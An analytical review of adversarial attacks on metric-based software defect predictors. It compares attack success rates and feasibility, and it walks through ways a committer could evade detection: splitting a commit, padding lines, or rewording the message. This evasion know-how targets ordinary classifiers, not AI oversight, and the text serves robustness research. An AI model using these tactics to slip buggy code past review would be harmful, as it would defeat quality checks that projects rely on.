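Most test rows in the Java and PostgreSQL data are clean, so most of the correct predictions under attack are for clean rows. Awal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on these two datasets after removing clean rows from the test sets to balance the classes. F1 rose to between 0.67 and 0.75 on the Java data and between 0.63 and 0.73 on PostgreSQL because the models had fewer clean rows to flag by mistake. AUC barely changed, so the models had not improved.

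On the balanced data, the maximum ASR was almost the same, at 85.9%, again for logistic regression on PostgreSQL with one altered metric, but the order of the models changed. With SHAP, the ASR for the random forest on the Java data rose from 29.1% to 44.6%, although the attack still altered two metrics. The random forest had clearly looked the most robust model on that dataset, but logistic regression now had a lower ASR, 41.0%. On PostgreSQL, the ASR rose from 66.7% to 83.6% for bagging and fell from 67.2% to 57.0% for the neural network.

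Some change of this kind is expected if an attack flips predictions for one class more easily than for the other. The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over buggy and clean rows, so it then depends on how many of each the test set contains.

### Other attacks rank the models differently

The choice of attack has a larger effect on the ranking than the choice of test data. These are the results for five of the seven models on the original Java data:

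| Model | SHAP-guided | PermuteAttack | ZOO | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.5% | 99.4% | 35.5% | 11.4% | 11.8% |
| Decision tree | 53.5% | 98.4% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Random forest | 29.1% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| AdaBoost | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 45.4% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 11.5% | 11.4% |

How robust a model appears depends on which attack is used to test it. PermuteAttack reversed none of AdaBoost's correct predictions, but the SHAP-guided attack reversed more of AdaBoost's correct predictions than of any other model's on this dataset. The random forest held up best against the SHAP-guided attack and worst against HopSkipJump. ZOO reversed none of the decision tree's correct predictions, while the Boundary Attack reversed 87.9% of them.

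ZOO's zero success rates are unsurprising, since tree-based models give it almost no gradient to follow. AdaBoost's zero against PermuteAttack may instead be due to how little its scores change. On the mobile-app data, Awal and colleagues found that the SHAP-guided attack moved AdaBoost's scores much less than those of the other models, but still reversed 72.2% of its correct predictions. Most of those scores must therefore have been close to 50% already. PermuteAttack uses changes in the score to guide its search, so small changes give it little indication of progress, even when predictions are easy to reverse.

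The low rates for the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump also look like failures of the attacks. Both start from a row that already has the opposite label and keep that label throughout, so they should almost always succeed. A rate of 11% suggests that they found no starting row for most commits. This would happen if the model gave nearly every random row the same label. If that label were "clean", for instance, the attacks could start only against buggy commits.

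The published scores allow a check. If a is accuracy and F is F1, the share of all test rows that are buggy and correctly flagged is

F(1 − a) / (2(1 − F)).

For the decision tree on the original Java data, this is 0.49 × 0.20 / (2 × 0.51) ≈ 0.096. Dividing by the accuracy of 0.80 shows that buggy rows make up about 12% of the correct predictions and clean rows about 88%. The table lists these shares next to the Boundary Attack's success rate.

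| Model | Java test set | Buggy share of correct predictions | Clean share | Boundary Attack ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Original | 12% | 88% | 87.9% |
| Decision tree | Balanced | 45% | 55% | 55.1% |
| AdaBoost | Original | 12% | 88% | 12.4% |
| AdaBoost | Balanced | 47% | 53% | 46.6% |
| Gradient boosting | Original | 11% | 89% | 11.5% |
| Gradient boosting | Balanced | 41% | 59% | 41.6% |

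In every row, the ASR nearly equals one of the two shares and changes with it when the balance of the test set changes. The attack seems to have reversed almost all of the decision tree's clean predictions and almost none of its buggy ones. For AdaBoost and gradient boosting, the pattern seems to be the opposite. Gradient boosting's 11.5% therefore mostly reflects how rare correctly flagged bugs are in the test set. PermuteAttack reversed 99.6% of the same model's correct predictions.

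A low ASR from one attack therefore does not establish that a model is robust, because the attack may simply have failed to find changes that exist. A fairer summary takes the highest rate that any of the attacks achieved:

| Model | Mobile apps | Java | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88.1% (PermuteAttack) | 99.4% (PermuteAttack) | 99.5% (ZOO) |
| Decision tree | 99.6% (PermuteAttack) | 98.4% (PermuteAttack) | 100% (PermuteAttack) |
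| Random forest | 99.9% (HopSkipJump) | 100% (HopSkipJump) | 99.6% (PermuteAttack) |
| Neural network | 99.9% (Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump) | 99.6% (PermuteAttack) | 93.5% (PermuteAttack) |
| AdaBoost | 72.2% (SHAP-guided) | 53.6% (SHAP-guided) | 77.3% (SHAP-guided) |
| Bagging | 76.4% (SHAP-guided) | 99.8% (HopSkipJump) | 100% (PermuteAttack) |
| Gradient boosting | 99.3% (PermuteAttack) | 99.6% (PermuteAttack) | 100% (PermuteAttack, balanced test set) |

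The highest rate is above 90% in 16 of the 21 cases. AdaBoost accounts for three of the five exceptions and has the lowest maximum on every dataset. It may be somewhat harder to attack, or four of the five attacks may just suit it badly. Different attacks can succeed on different commits, so the share of commits whose prediction at least one attack reverses may be higher than any of these maxima.

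The attacks with the highest success rates also change more of each row. PermuteAttack typically changes three to seven metrics, and HopSkipJump changes all of them. Awal and colleagues argue that their explanation-guided attack better balances ASR against the number of metrics changed. They support this with win rates, the share of model-and-dataset pairs in which one attack does better than another. Across all six datasets, their attack had a higher ASR than PermuteAttack in only 17% of pairs, but it changed fewer metrics in 95%. It had a higher ASR than ZOO in 55% of pairs, and than the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump in 53% each.

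These win rates favour the explanation-guided attack in two ways. For each pair, Awal and colleagues compare the best result from three explainers with a single result from the rival attack. Several of the wins over the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump also come from cases where those attacks apparently had no row to start from.

### Do the explanations make the difference?

Awal and colleagues also ran their two controls, the lowest-ranked metrics and random ones, on defect data. On PostgreSQL, changing the metrics that SHAP ranked highest reversed between about 57% and 87% of correct predictions, depending on the model. Changing the lowest-ranked metrics reversed at most 19%, and random ones at most 20%. For the logistic regression with the highest ASR, 86.6%, the two controls reached 19% and 13%. The results were similar on the balanced Java data, where neither control exceeded 16%.

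The metrics PyExplainer identified as important were less useful. Against the random forest on the balanced Java data, changing them reversed 9% of correct predictions, compared with 7% for the least important metrics and 5% for random ones. Against AdaBoost on the balanced PostgreSQL data, changing either PyExplainer's metrics or random ones reversed about 19% in each case. Awal and colleagues say their attack beats the controls by a large margin on the balanced data, which is true with SHAP and LIME but not for every PyExplainer result.

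LIME also had a weak result against a model outside defect prediction, a logistic regression that detects duplicated code. Attacks that changed the metrics LIME picked succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 50% for randomly picked metrics. The model's six inputs all measure how similar two pieces of code are, so it may matter little which of them an attacker changes.

The random control is also weaker than its name suggests, because Awal and colleagues deliberately excluded the top k metrics from it. In a dataset with six metrics and k = 2, a truly random pair would include at least one of the top two 60% of the time. An attacker without an explainer would therefore probably do better than the control, at least when the dataset has few metrics.

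### Directed changes and ordinary noise

The large gap between SHAP's choices and the controls suggests that a model can tolerate sizeable errors in many metrics and still be easy to attack through one or two others. A privacy study by Khan, Swati and colleagues (2025), *Cluster-guided LLM-Based Anonymization of Software Analytics Data*, gives some loosely related evidence. Its method is meant to let companies share commit data without revealing how much code each developer writes, and it replaces only two metrics, lines added and lines deleted.

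The method first groups commits that have similar values for another metric, such as the number of developers. A large language model then uses summary statistics for each group to choose a range of plausible values, and the method draws new numbers from that range. For example, a developer who adds close to 120 lines in every commit might appear in the shared data as adding 65, then 102, then 154.

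Khan and colleagues trained random forests on the altered data from six open-source projects. They measured privacy by simulating an attacker who knows the other metrics and tries to infer the two hidden ones. The attacker failed in 90.2% of queries, and the models had a mean F1 of 47.5%. With an older method, the attacker failed in only 66.0% of queries, but the mean F1 was almost the same, at 47.1%. Across all five methods, mean F1 ranged from 41.0% to 47.8%, and the differences between the new method and the older ones were not statistically significant.

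So disguising the size metrics more heavily did not clearly make the models worse, but this is only loosely comparable to an attack. Khan and colleagues trained their models on the altered values, so the models could learn to rely less on them, whereas an attacker changes the row after training. They also give no F1 for the six projects' original data, so the total effect of the changes is unknown. And F1 can stay level while many predictions change, if the new mistakes and new correct answers roughly cancel out. An attack success rate counts every correct prediction lost, without subtracting the errors that the same change would have fixed.

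### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments or published a comparable attack on metric-based defect predictors in 2025 or 2026, so the figures for these models come mainly from one research group. That group's *Large Language Models as Robust Data Generators in Software Analytics* (2025) applies nine attacks to six pretrained models, but the tasks involve duplicated code, code summaries and the sentiment of review discussions, not defect prediction. *ReDef* (2025) tests defect prediction, but on code language models rather than metric-based ones.

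The closest independent support comes from phishing-website detection, where classifiers also work from a table of features. The attack in *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) likewise chooses which features to change by their importance. It reduced the detection rate for phishing sites to zero for logistic regression and two neural networks, and by more than 96% for every tree-based model tested. In these experiments, the attack could change any feature in either direction, even to values a real website could not have.

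## Are the changes small, and could a real commit contain them?

An attack that alters only one of six metrics can still change that metric by a very large amount. For the mobile-app data, Awal and colleagues list the standard deviation of each metric, which the attack uses as its fixed step. The table shows the effect of one step on each metric of the example commit whose risk score rose from 33% to 54%. The last column gives the number of times the value doubles, counting from the value plus one to allow for zeros.

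| Metric | Commit | One step | After one step | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nd (directories) | 1 | 14 | 15 | 3.0 |
| nf (files) | 4 | 72 | 76 | 3.9 |
| la (lines added) | 25 | 8,377 | 8,402 | 8.3 |
| ld (lines deleted) | 0 | 5,592 | 5,592 | 12.4 |
| ndev (developers) | 4 | 10 | 14 | 1.6 |
| nuc (earlier changes) | 1 | 229 | 230 | 6.9 |

One step in la increases the number of lines a commit adds from 25 to 8,402, but ℓ0 is only 1 because it counts the features changed. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) object to ℓ0 attacks in general in *CaFA* because these attacks allow such large changes.

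### Why one standard deviation is so large

A few enormous commits inflate the standard deviation. Huang, Xia and Lo (2017), in *Supervised vs Unsupervised Models*, examined how many lines each commit changes in the open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues had published. In every project, most commits were small and a few were very large. The standard deviation squares each commit's distance from the average, so very large commits have a disproportionate effect on it. If 999 commits add 30 lines each and one imports a library of 265,000 lines, the standard deviation is about 8,375. This is almost the same as in the mobile-app data, although none of the 1,000 commits adds close to 8,375 lines.

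If a metric follows a bell curve, a commit one standard deviation above the average is at the 84th percentile, which is high but ordinary. In the invented data, though, a 30-line commit that moves up by one standard deviation becomes larger than all but one of the other commits. Measuring the change in percentiles would show how large this jump is. An attack limited to ten percentile points could move a median commit no higher than the 60th percentile.

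A log scale would also show this, because it compares ratios. Adding 8,377 lines to an ordinary commit of 25 lines is an extreme change, more than eight doublings, but adding the same number to a huge commit of 20,000 lines is a modest one, about half a doubling.

SHAP ranks ndev first for logistic regression on the mobile apps, so the attack's 75.8% success rate there appears to come from changing ndev alone. Ndev is also the least distorted metric in this dataset. Adding ten developers is a big change for a file that four people have worked on, but it is far less extreme than adding 8,377 lines. Awal and colleagues do not report success rates for smaller steps, so it is unknown how many of these predictions would change if ndev rose by two or three.

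The Postgres results use different units, because Awal and colleagues normalised that dataset in the same way as Kamei and colleagues. *Investigation of Dataset Features for Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2021) explains that this method divides la and ld by lt, and lt by nf. A step in la therefore changes the ratio of new lines to existing ones. Huang and colleagues, following Kamei's method, also take logarithms of every metric except fix. If Awal and colleagues did the same, one step multiplies a metric by a roughly constant factor, which is a fairer unit for skewed data. Awal and colleagues list no standard deviations for Postgres, so their paper does not show how large the one-metric change behind the 86.6% success rate was.

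Normalising also ties the columns together, so changing one column can change more than one fact about the commit. Suppose a commit adds 20 lines to two files that have 400 lines between them. The la column holds 20/400 = 0.05 and the lt column holds 400/2 = 200. If an attack doubles only the lt column, the two files must have 800 lines between them, and the commit must add 40 lines to keep the la column at 0.05.

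### Rows that no commit could have

Many of these rows do not describe a possible commit, although a large change alone would not rule one out. Kamei and colleagues take the number of directories (nd) from the paths of the modified files. Each file is in exactly one directory, so four files can be in at most four directories. If nd is raised from 1 to 15 while the number of files (nf) stays at 4, the row describes a commit that cannot exist.

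The published example, which raised nd and ld, has this problem too. The PyExplainer version adds the step to a threshold, so the altered row has four files in at least 14 directories, unless the threshold for nd was negative.

The definitions of the metrics imply several such rules:

- ns ≤ nd ≤ nf, because each file has one directory and each directory belongs to one subsystem.
- nf ≤ la + ld, because a modified file normally has at least one added or deleted line. Renamed files and binary files are exceptions.
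- ld ≤ lt, because a commit cannot delete more lines than the files contained.
- sexp ≤ exp and rexp ≤ exp, because an author's commits to one subsystem are a subset of all their commits, and rexp counts older commits for less.
- fix is 0 or 1.

Under the first rule, raising nd by one step without raising nf is impossible for any commit with fewer than 15 files, because every commit touches at least one directory and the step adds 14. Against the mobile-app decision tree, raising ndev and nd together breaks this rule for such commits. Changing ndev alone does not break it and was only 8.5 points less successful. Changing nf as well still leaves the example commit impossible, because 25 added lines cannot be spread across 76 files.

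The fix metric has a different problem because it records whether a commit fixes a bug and can only be 0 or 1. The standard deviation of such a column is at most 0.5, so one step always produces an impossible value, such as 0.5 or 1.5. If an attack on the Postgres data changed fix, the altered row could not describe a real commit.

In datasets such as Kamei's, where nuc counts the distinct commits that last changed each modified file, nuc also cannot exceed nf, the number of modified files. The mobile-app data must define nuc differently, because its standard deviation is 229 for nuc and only 72 for nf. Under Kamei's definition, commits would have to modify at least 217 files on average to produce those figures.

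Awal and colleagues discard negative values and say that this keeps the altered rows valid. Their source for the ℓ0 criterion, *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, asks for more. An altered row x* with label y must satisfy

P(x* | y) > ε, and x*_i = x_i for every immutable feature i.

The first condition rules out combinations of values that hardly ever occur, such as a year of birth later than the year of death. The second rules out changes to facts that an attacker cannot alter in real life, such as a patient's blood type. A row with four files in 15 directories fails the first condition, and a row with ten extra past developers arguably fails the second.

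### How often do altered rows obey the rules?

Awal and colleagues do not report how many of their successful rows are possible. Ben-Tov and colleagues measure this for other kinds of data with a feasible success rate:

(rows that the model misclassifies and that obey the rules) / (all test rows).

Their system finds rules automatically by searching a dataset for values that almost never occur together. For commits, such a rule might be "not both nf ≤ 4 and nd > 4". The system then looks for a small change that makes a neural network misclassify a row, and adjusts the altered row until it obeys the rules.

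One experiment tested attacks on a phishing detector and checked the altered rows against rules found by an older algorithm. A standard gradient attack that ignored the rules produced rows that obeyed them only about 3% of the time. The paper's own attack limits how many features change and how far each one moves, and its rows obeyed the rules 78% of the time even before any adjustment. With the adjustment, 88% of test rows were both misclassified and within the rules.

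These rates depend on the quality of the rules. On a bank-marketing dataset, rules from the same older algorithm rejected only 8% of rows that the researchers had deliberately made invalid. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore also tried to build the altered websites by hand. They changed up to about 55% of 11 real phishing pages so that the detector missed them. Enforcing the automatically found rules worked no better than just altering few features, because the rules did not capture subtle links between features, such as the proportions of different kinds of hyperlink.

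This partly supports the ℓ0 criterion, since changing fewer features can break fewer relationships between features. But the criterion works less well when two features are closely linked, as directories and files are, and the attack changes only one. The phishing attack also limited how far each feature moved, which the explanation-guided attack doesn't do.

PermuteAttack takes its values from real commits, so it doesn't produce a commit that is half a bug fix. But it can still combine a count of 15 changed directories from one commit with a count of four changed files from another, which is impossible in a real commit because four files can't be in 15 directories.

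### What can a committer change?

Even if a row of metric values is possible, the person making the commit may not be able to produce it. They have much more control over some of the 14 standard metrics than over others.

| Control | Metrics | How to change them |
|---|---|---|
| Free | fix | Reword the commit message |
| At a cost | la, ld | Pad the commit or reformat lines to raise them, split the commit to lower them |
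| At a cost | ns, nd, nf, entropy | Touch extra files or split the commit |
| Fixed by the files' history | lt, ndev, age, nuc | Choose different files |
| Fixed by the author's history | exp, rexp, sexp | Make more commits first or use another account |

The only metric that a commit's author can change freely is fix. Kamei and colleagues set it by searching the commit message for words such as "bug", "fix" and "patch", so the author can switch it on or off by choosing different words. When committing, the author cannot change the number of people who have worked on a file from four to 14. Two of the six mobile-app metrics, ndev and nuc, depend on a file's history in this way, and ndev ranks first by SHAP.

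An author can sometimes change a commit's history metrics by making another commit first. Suppose a commit will modify five files, and the last change to each came from a different commit. Under Kamei's definitions, nuc, which counts those distinct last commits, is 5. If the author first makes a trivial commit to all five files, nuc drops to 1. But the trivial commit also cuts age, the average time since the last change, to almost nothing. Kamei and colleagues found that a longer gap is associated with lower risk in open-source projects, so the extra commit may lower the risk score through nuc and raise it through age.

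### From an altered row to an altered commit

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out a general theory of when an attack on features can become an attack on the object itself. They write φ for the procedure that turns an object into features. Here φ is the script that computes a commit's metrics. Many different commits give the same row, and some rows correspond to no commit, so an attacker cannot simply run φ backwards. They have to edit the commit c with some transformation T and see which row comes out:

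φ(T(c)) = x + δ + η.

Here x is the original row, δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η represents the side effects, which are changes the edit causes in other features. In the trivial-commit trick, the drop in nuc is δ and the drop in age is η. Side effects can help or hurt the attacker, and for software they are usually impossible to calculate in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues ask the designer of such an attack to specify four things: which edits are available, which behaviour must stay the same, whether the result looks plausible to a person, and whether it survives automatic clean-up. For example, an attacker could pad a commit with 8,377 lines of comments. Anyone can add comments, and they don't change how the program behaves. In the six-metric mobile-app data, padding a file that the commit already modifies would change only la, the number of lines added. But a reviewer would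 notice thousands of pointless comments, and a script that ignored comments when counting lines would cancel the attack.

They also prove two results about the link between the two kinds of attack:

- A real object can fool the model only if some altered row fools it within the limits that real objects impose.
- If such a row exists, and the attacker can produce every permitted change to the features exactly, then a real object that fools the model exists too.

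Images can meet the condition in the second result because an attacker can set each pixel independently. Commits do not meet it because their metrics depend on each other. The number of directories a commit touches depends on which files it changes, and the number of developers depends on those files' history. An attacker can still restrict the search to the features they control exactly. For a commit, these would include fix and la (lines added), though the attacker controls la exactly only when increasing it.

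Awal and colleagues answer the feasibility objection by limiting their claim. They leave the effect of altered metrics on the code outside the scope of their study because they had tables of metrics, not source code, and the models take metrics as input. On this reading, the attack is a stress test of the classifier. The first of the two results gives such a test some value, because a model that no permissible row of metrics could fool would also be safe from every real commit.

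The explanation-guided attack's success rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve by editing commits. The attack tries only one large step per metric, so it misses other changes that might work, and many of the rows it does find could not come from a real commit.

Attackers can fool software models even though it is difficult to work backwards from features to a program. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked an Android malware detector by transplanting pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. They produced thousands of working apps that evaded both the detector and a hardened version of it, and each app took a few minutes on average to make.

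### Counting cost instead of metrics

If ℓ0 is a poor measure of a change to a commit, the attacker's cost may be a better one. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a change to a table is imperceptible. They give the example of a fraudster who raises a payment from $200 to $201 or switches from an Android phone to an iPhone. Nobody can say which of these is too small to notice, but each has a price. Their attacker looks for any permitted row that changes the prediction with

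cost(x, x′) ≤ budget.

Raising a feature's value can take more or less effort than lowering it, and the effort can add up as the attacker changes more features. This fits commits, where adding lines takes seconds but removing them may mean splitting the work into two commits.

Ranking attacks by effort can give the opposite order to ranking them by ℓ0. In the invented model, z = −3 + 0.01 la + 0.2 nf + 0.3 ndev, the commit with 40 lines, 3 files and 4 developers has z = −0.8. The author could cross the boundary by adding 81 lines of padding, which changes only la, or by editing one line in another file that three other developers have worked on. The one-line edit raises la to 41, nf to 4 and ndev to 7, so z becomes 0.31 and the score 58%. It is the larger attack by ℓ0 because it changes three metrics instead of one, but it takes much less effort because the author types one line instead of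 81.

Kireev and colleagues add that successful attacks differ in value. They define an attack's utility as

utility = gain − cost,

and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility exceeds some margin. A saboteur who wants to get a bug into the product gains nothing from a false alarm. They would want to lower the score, and splitting a commit is one realistic way. Suppose a buggy commit adds 100 lines in 5 files that 5 developers have worked on. The invented model gives z = 0.5 and a score of 62%, so it flags the commit. The author now submits the same work in two parts:

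| Commit | la | nf | ndev | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| First part | 40 | 2 | 3 | −1.3 | 21% |
| Second part | 60 | 3 | 4 | −0.6 | 35% |

The two groups of files share two developers, so the counts of 3 and 4 are consistent with 5 in total. Both parts now pass as clean, although the final code is identical. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish this outcome from a false alarm.

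### False alarms and missed bugs

The explanation-guided attack can hardly hide a bug in a small commit like the mobile-app example, because the rule against negative values means it can only raise metrics. Huang and colleagues note that higher values of all six metrics usually go with higher risk, so raising them should mostly change predictions from clean to buggy.

There are exceptions. PyExplainer's explanation of the same commit also marks metrics whose increase would lower the risk score. Metrics can also be lowered in commits where their values are large enough. For la, the commit must add at least 8,377 lines, but for ndev, it's enough that at least ten developers have previously changed the files.

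Awal and colleagues do not report how many reversed predictions were false alarms and how many were missed bugs, but a minimum number of false alarms can be calculated from their published figures for logistic regression on Postgres. The test set has 1,524 clean commits and 520 buggy ones. An accuracy of 75% means about 1,533 correct predictions, and the attack reversed 86.6% of them, or about 1,328. At most 520 of those can be buggy commits, so at least 808 are clean commits that became false alarms.

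The F1 score gives tighter limits. By the formula used for the Boundary Attack, an F1 of 0.57 implies that the model had caught about 339 bugs and correctly cleared about 1,194 clean commits. Only about 205 of these predictions stayed correct after the attack. The attack therefore turned at least about 134 caught bugs into missed bugs (the number if all 205 were caught bugs) and at least about 989 clean commits into false alarms (the number if all 205 were clean commits).

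The second column of the table repeats the calculation for the balanced test set, assuming that it has 520 commits of each class.

| Logistic regression, Postgres | Original test set | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 1,533 | 749 |
| Clean commits among them | 1,194 | 439 |
| Buggy commits among them | 339 | 309 |
| Reversed by the attack | 1,328 | 643 |
| Still correct | 205 | 106 |
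| False alarms, at least | 989 | 333 |
| Missed bugs, at least | 134 | 203 |

Without the F1 score, we could conclude only that the balanced test set includes at least about 123 missed bugs. Rounding in the published scores could move the limits for the original test set by up to about 25. The model appears to have caught fewer bugs in the balanced run, so Awal and colleagues may have retrained it or split the data differently.

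False alarms outnumber missed bugs in the original test set mainly because it contains many more clean commits than buggy ones. In the balanced run, the attack made the model miss at least 66% of the bugs it had caught. If the attack's success rate for each class was the same in both runs, the two overall success rates imply that it reversed about 87% of correct predictions for clean commits and 84% for buggy ones.

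So the attack on Postgres worked in both directions, unlike the one-way attack on the small mobile-app commit. Raising a given metric always pushes a logistic regression's score the same way, so an attack that altered one top-ranked metric throughout must have raised it in some commits and lowered it in others. Normalisation probably made this possible, because it changes how large one standard deviation is relative to a typical value.

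### What access does the attacker need?

Awal and colleagues assume the attacker has the training and test data. They also describe using surrogate models, which the attacker trains on similar data in the hope that changes that fool the surrogate will also fool the real model. This access is realistic for an open-source project, where anyone can download the commit history, compute the metrics and run SZZ to label the commits. A company's own developers could often do the same.

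The assumption that the attacker can intercept the row of metrics and change it is much harder to justify. Awal and colleagues also give dead code and redundant lines as examples of ways to fool a defect predictor, but those are edits to the commit, and the experiments include none of them.

An attacker who could overwrite a commit's row of metrics would have little reason to alter only one or two of them, because they could paste in the whole row of a harmless commit that the model already classifies as clean. Keeping the change small would matter only if somebody compared the row with the commit, and that person would also notice that four files cannot be in 15 directories.

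A developer who can only write commits doesn't need to break into the pipeline, but has fewer options. They can reword the message, pad or split the commit, and choose which files to change and when. No published study appears to have measured how often these tactics change a metric-based model's prediction.

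## Does a changed prediction show that the model was wrong?

A picture of a cat still shows a cat after an attacker alters a few pixels, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake. But a commit that grows from 25 added lines to 8,402 is a different commit, and it may well contain a bug that the original did not. The attack success rate (ASR) does not distinguish between these cases. Awal and colleagues describe reversed predictions as lost accuracy, which is right only if a commit's true label stays the same when its metrics change.

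Let c be the original commit, y(c) its true label, and c′ a commit that has the altered row x′. The attack succeeds if

f(x′) ≠ y(c),

but the model is wrong about c′ only if

f(x′) ≠ y(c′).

The two conditions are equivalent if y(c′) = y(c), but nobody can check this from a row of metrics, because it contains no code.

### Three kinds of reversal

Sometimes the true label stays the same and the model is wrong. In *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing*, Niu, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe a commit to the Java project commons-vfs that only adds modifiers (keywords that qualify a declaration) to parameters, variables and attributes. It adds 20 lines and deletes 20 across nine files. They judge the commit clean, but a logistic regression on Kamei's 14 metrics predicted a bug. Suppose a developer added the same edits to the invented commit from earlier, which adds 40 lines in 3 files that 4 developers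 have worked on. The commit would then add 60 lines in 12 files. If the same four developers had worked on all the files, the invented model's z would rise from −0.8 to 1.2 and its score from 31% to 77%, although the extra edits add no bug.

In other cases the true label plausibly changes, and the prediction should change with it. Suppose each added line has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a bug. Increasing the number of added lines in a commit from 25 to 8,402 then raises the chance that it is buggy from about 2.5% (1 − 0.999²⁵) to above 99.9%, so a model that still predicted "clean" would almost certainly be wrong.

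Some altered rows, such as one with four files in 15 directories, don't correspond to any commit. A prediction for such a row is neither right nor wrong, because there is no code that could contain a bug.

Awal and colleagues had no source code, so they could not separate model errors from justified changes.

In their scenario, the attacker intercepts the row and leaves the commit alone, so the commit's label can't change and the new prediction is wrong about it. But the model has received false data, and a better model might have given the same answer. Many commits can share a row, so a row has no true label, only a proportion of commits that are buggy. *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Gerrit, a code-review tool. A developer replaced a database call with a variable that sometimes held only part of the data. Nobody discovered this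 for two years, and then another commit put the call back. Each edit replaced one line, so a model that saw only the size of the edit could not be right about both, because the first introduced a bug and the second removed it.

Even a perfect model can have a high ASR. In a hypothetical project, a commit is buggy exactly when it adds more than 100 lines, and 80% of commits add 100 or fewer. A model that has learned this rule never makes a mistake. Adding 8,377 lines to every commit changes all the model's clean predictions to buggy and leaves its buggy predictions unchanged, so its ASR is 80%. A model that labels every commit clean has an ASR of zero but catches no bugs.

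### Reliance on size

The attacks still point to a weakness in metric-based models, which rely heavily on how large a commit is and how widely its changes are spread. The prediction may change when one of these properties changes, even if the risk doesn't.

A 2021 experiment gives an idea of how heavily the field relied on size. Zeng and colleagues tested whether DeepJIT and CC2Vec, two neural networks that read the commit, outperformed older methods. They collected 310,370 commits from six open-source projects, of which SZZ labelled 81,300 buggy. For the main comparison, they took three years of commits from each project, trained on the earliest 80% and tested on the rest. They also built LApredict, a deliberately simple logistic regression whose only input is the number of lines added.

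The table gives the AUC of each model, along with that of a logistic regression on all 14 of Kamei's metrics.

| Project | LApredict | DeepJIT | CC2Vec | 14 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qt | 0.744 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.665 |
| OpenStack | 0.749 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.725 |
| Eclipse JDT | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.665 | 0.674 |
| Eclipse Platform | 0.746 | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.640 |
| Gerrit | 0.750 | 0.703 | 0.699 | 0.657 |
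| Go | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.692 | 0.675 |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.673 |

LApredict had the highest AUC on four of the six projects and a lower AUC than both neural networks on Platform and Go. It trained in about a hundredth of a second, compared with 15 minutes for CC2Vec. It also beat the 14-metric model on every project, so the 13 other metrics made that model worse.

Zeng and colleagues also trained each model on the other five projects instead of the one under test. DeepJIT's mean AUC fell from 0.707 to 0.681, while LApredict's stayed the same to four decimal places on every project, which they present as an advantage. But AUC depends only on how a model ranks commits, and LApredict, a logistic regression with one input, ranks them by lines added whenever its weight is positive. Sorting the commits by lines added would give the same AUC without training a model.

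The published code for DeepJIT, one of the neural networks, also reduced each code change to a rough measure of size. It replaced the text of each changed file with a fixed label, up to ten labels per commit, so the model could learn from the change only roughly how many files the commit touched. When Zeng and colleagues restored the actual code, the mean AUC on Qt and OpenStack fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

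Later results are less favourable to line counting. Niu and colleagues tested LApredict on 21 Java projects, where it caught only 3.2% of buggy commits, for an F1 of 5.9%, and they conclude that it does not work on this dataset. However, its AUC was 69.4%, higher than that of three of the other four metric-based models they ran. LApredict still ranked commits reasonably well but almost never scored one high enough to flag it, probably because fewer than one commit in ten is buggy. The two best models that take the code as input reached an AUC of about 74%, so by then the code did add information beyond a line count.

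A model this dependent on size will change its predictions when an attacker adds thousands of lines. Whether the change is an error depends on why size predicts bugs. If more code means more chances for a mistake, the model's predictions should depend on size, but not on lines that don't affect the program's behavior.

### Refactoring as a natural test

Developers often refactor code, which means restructuring it without changing what the program does, for instance by renaming a variable or moving a method to another file. These changes raise a commit's metrics but add no bug if done correctly, so they can test robustness without an attacker or invented rows. In JIT-Defects4J, a dataset of about 27,000 commits, Niu and colleagues found that 41.3% of commits included some refactoring, which involved 10.8% of all added lines.

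Niu and colleagues were mainly concerned that refactoring corrupts the labels. The labelling procedure attributes a bug to the last commit that changed the faulty line. In the ant-ivy project, it picked a commit that had only moved the line from another file. In another case, a developer renamed a variable and had to update a second line that used it, and the procedure later attributed a bug in that line to the rename. Niu and colleagues call such knock-on edits propagation. A single line can also combine refactoring with a real edit, as when a developer renames a variable and changes its value at the same time. If the new value is wrong, that commit did introduce the bug.

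To separate these cases, they built a tool called CAT, for code change tactics. It works in four steps:

1. List the lines that a commit adds and deletes.
2. Use an existing tool, RefactoringMiner, to find the lines involved in refactoring, and follow references to renamed or altered items to find propagation.
3. Pair each new line with the old line it replaces, using text similarity where RefactoringMiner gives no match.
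4. Compare the two lines. If they differ in any way that the refactoring does not explain, mark the line as containing a real edit.

When the labelling procedure reaches a line that a commit only refactored, CAT finds the older version of the line and continues the search from there until it reaches a commit that made a real edit. Two of the researchers checked 180 of CAT's classifications by hand and found up to 95% correct.

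Niu and colleagues relabelled 1,676 of the 12,594 lines marked as introducing bugs, or about 13%. This changed the labels of 145 commits from buggy to clean and 210 from clean to buggy. They left out 35 of the newly buggy commits because the dataset excludes very large changes, so the experiments used 320 corrected labels. These make up about 1% of all commits, but the dataset has only about 2,400 buggy ones.

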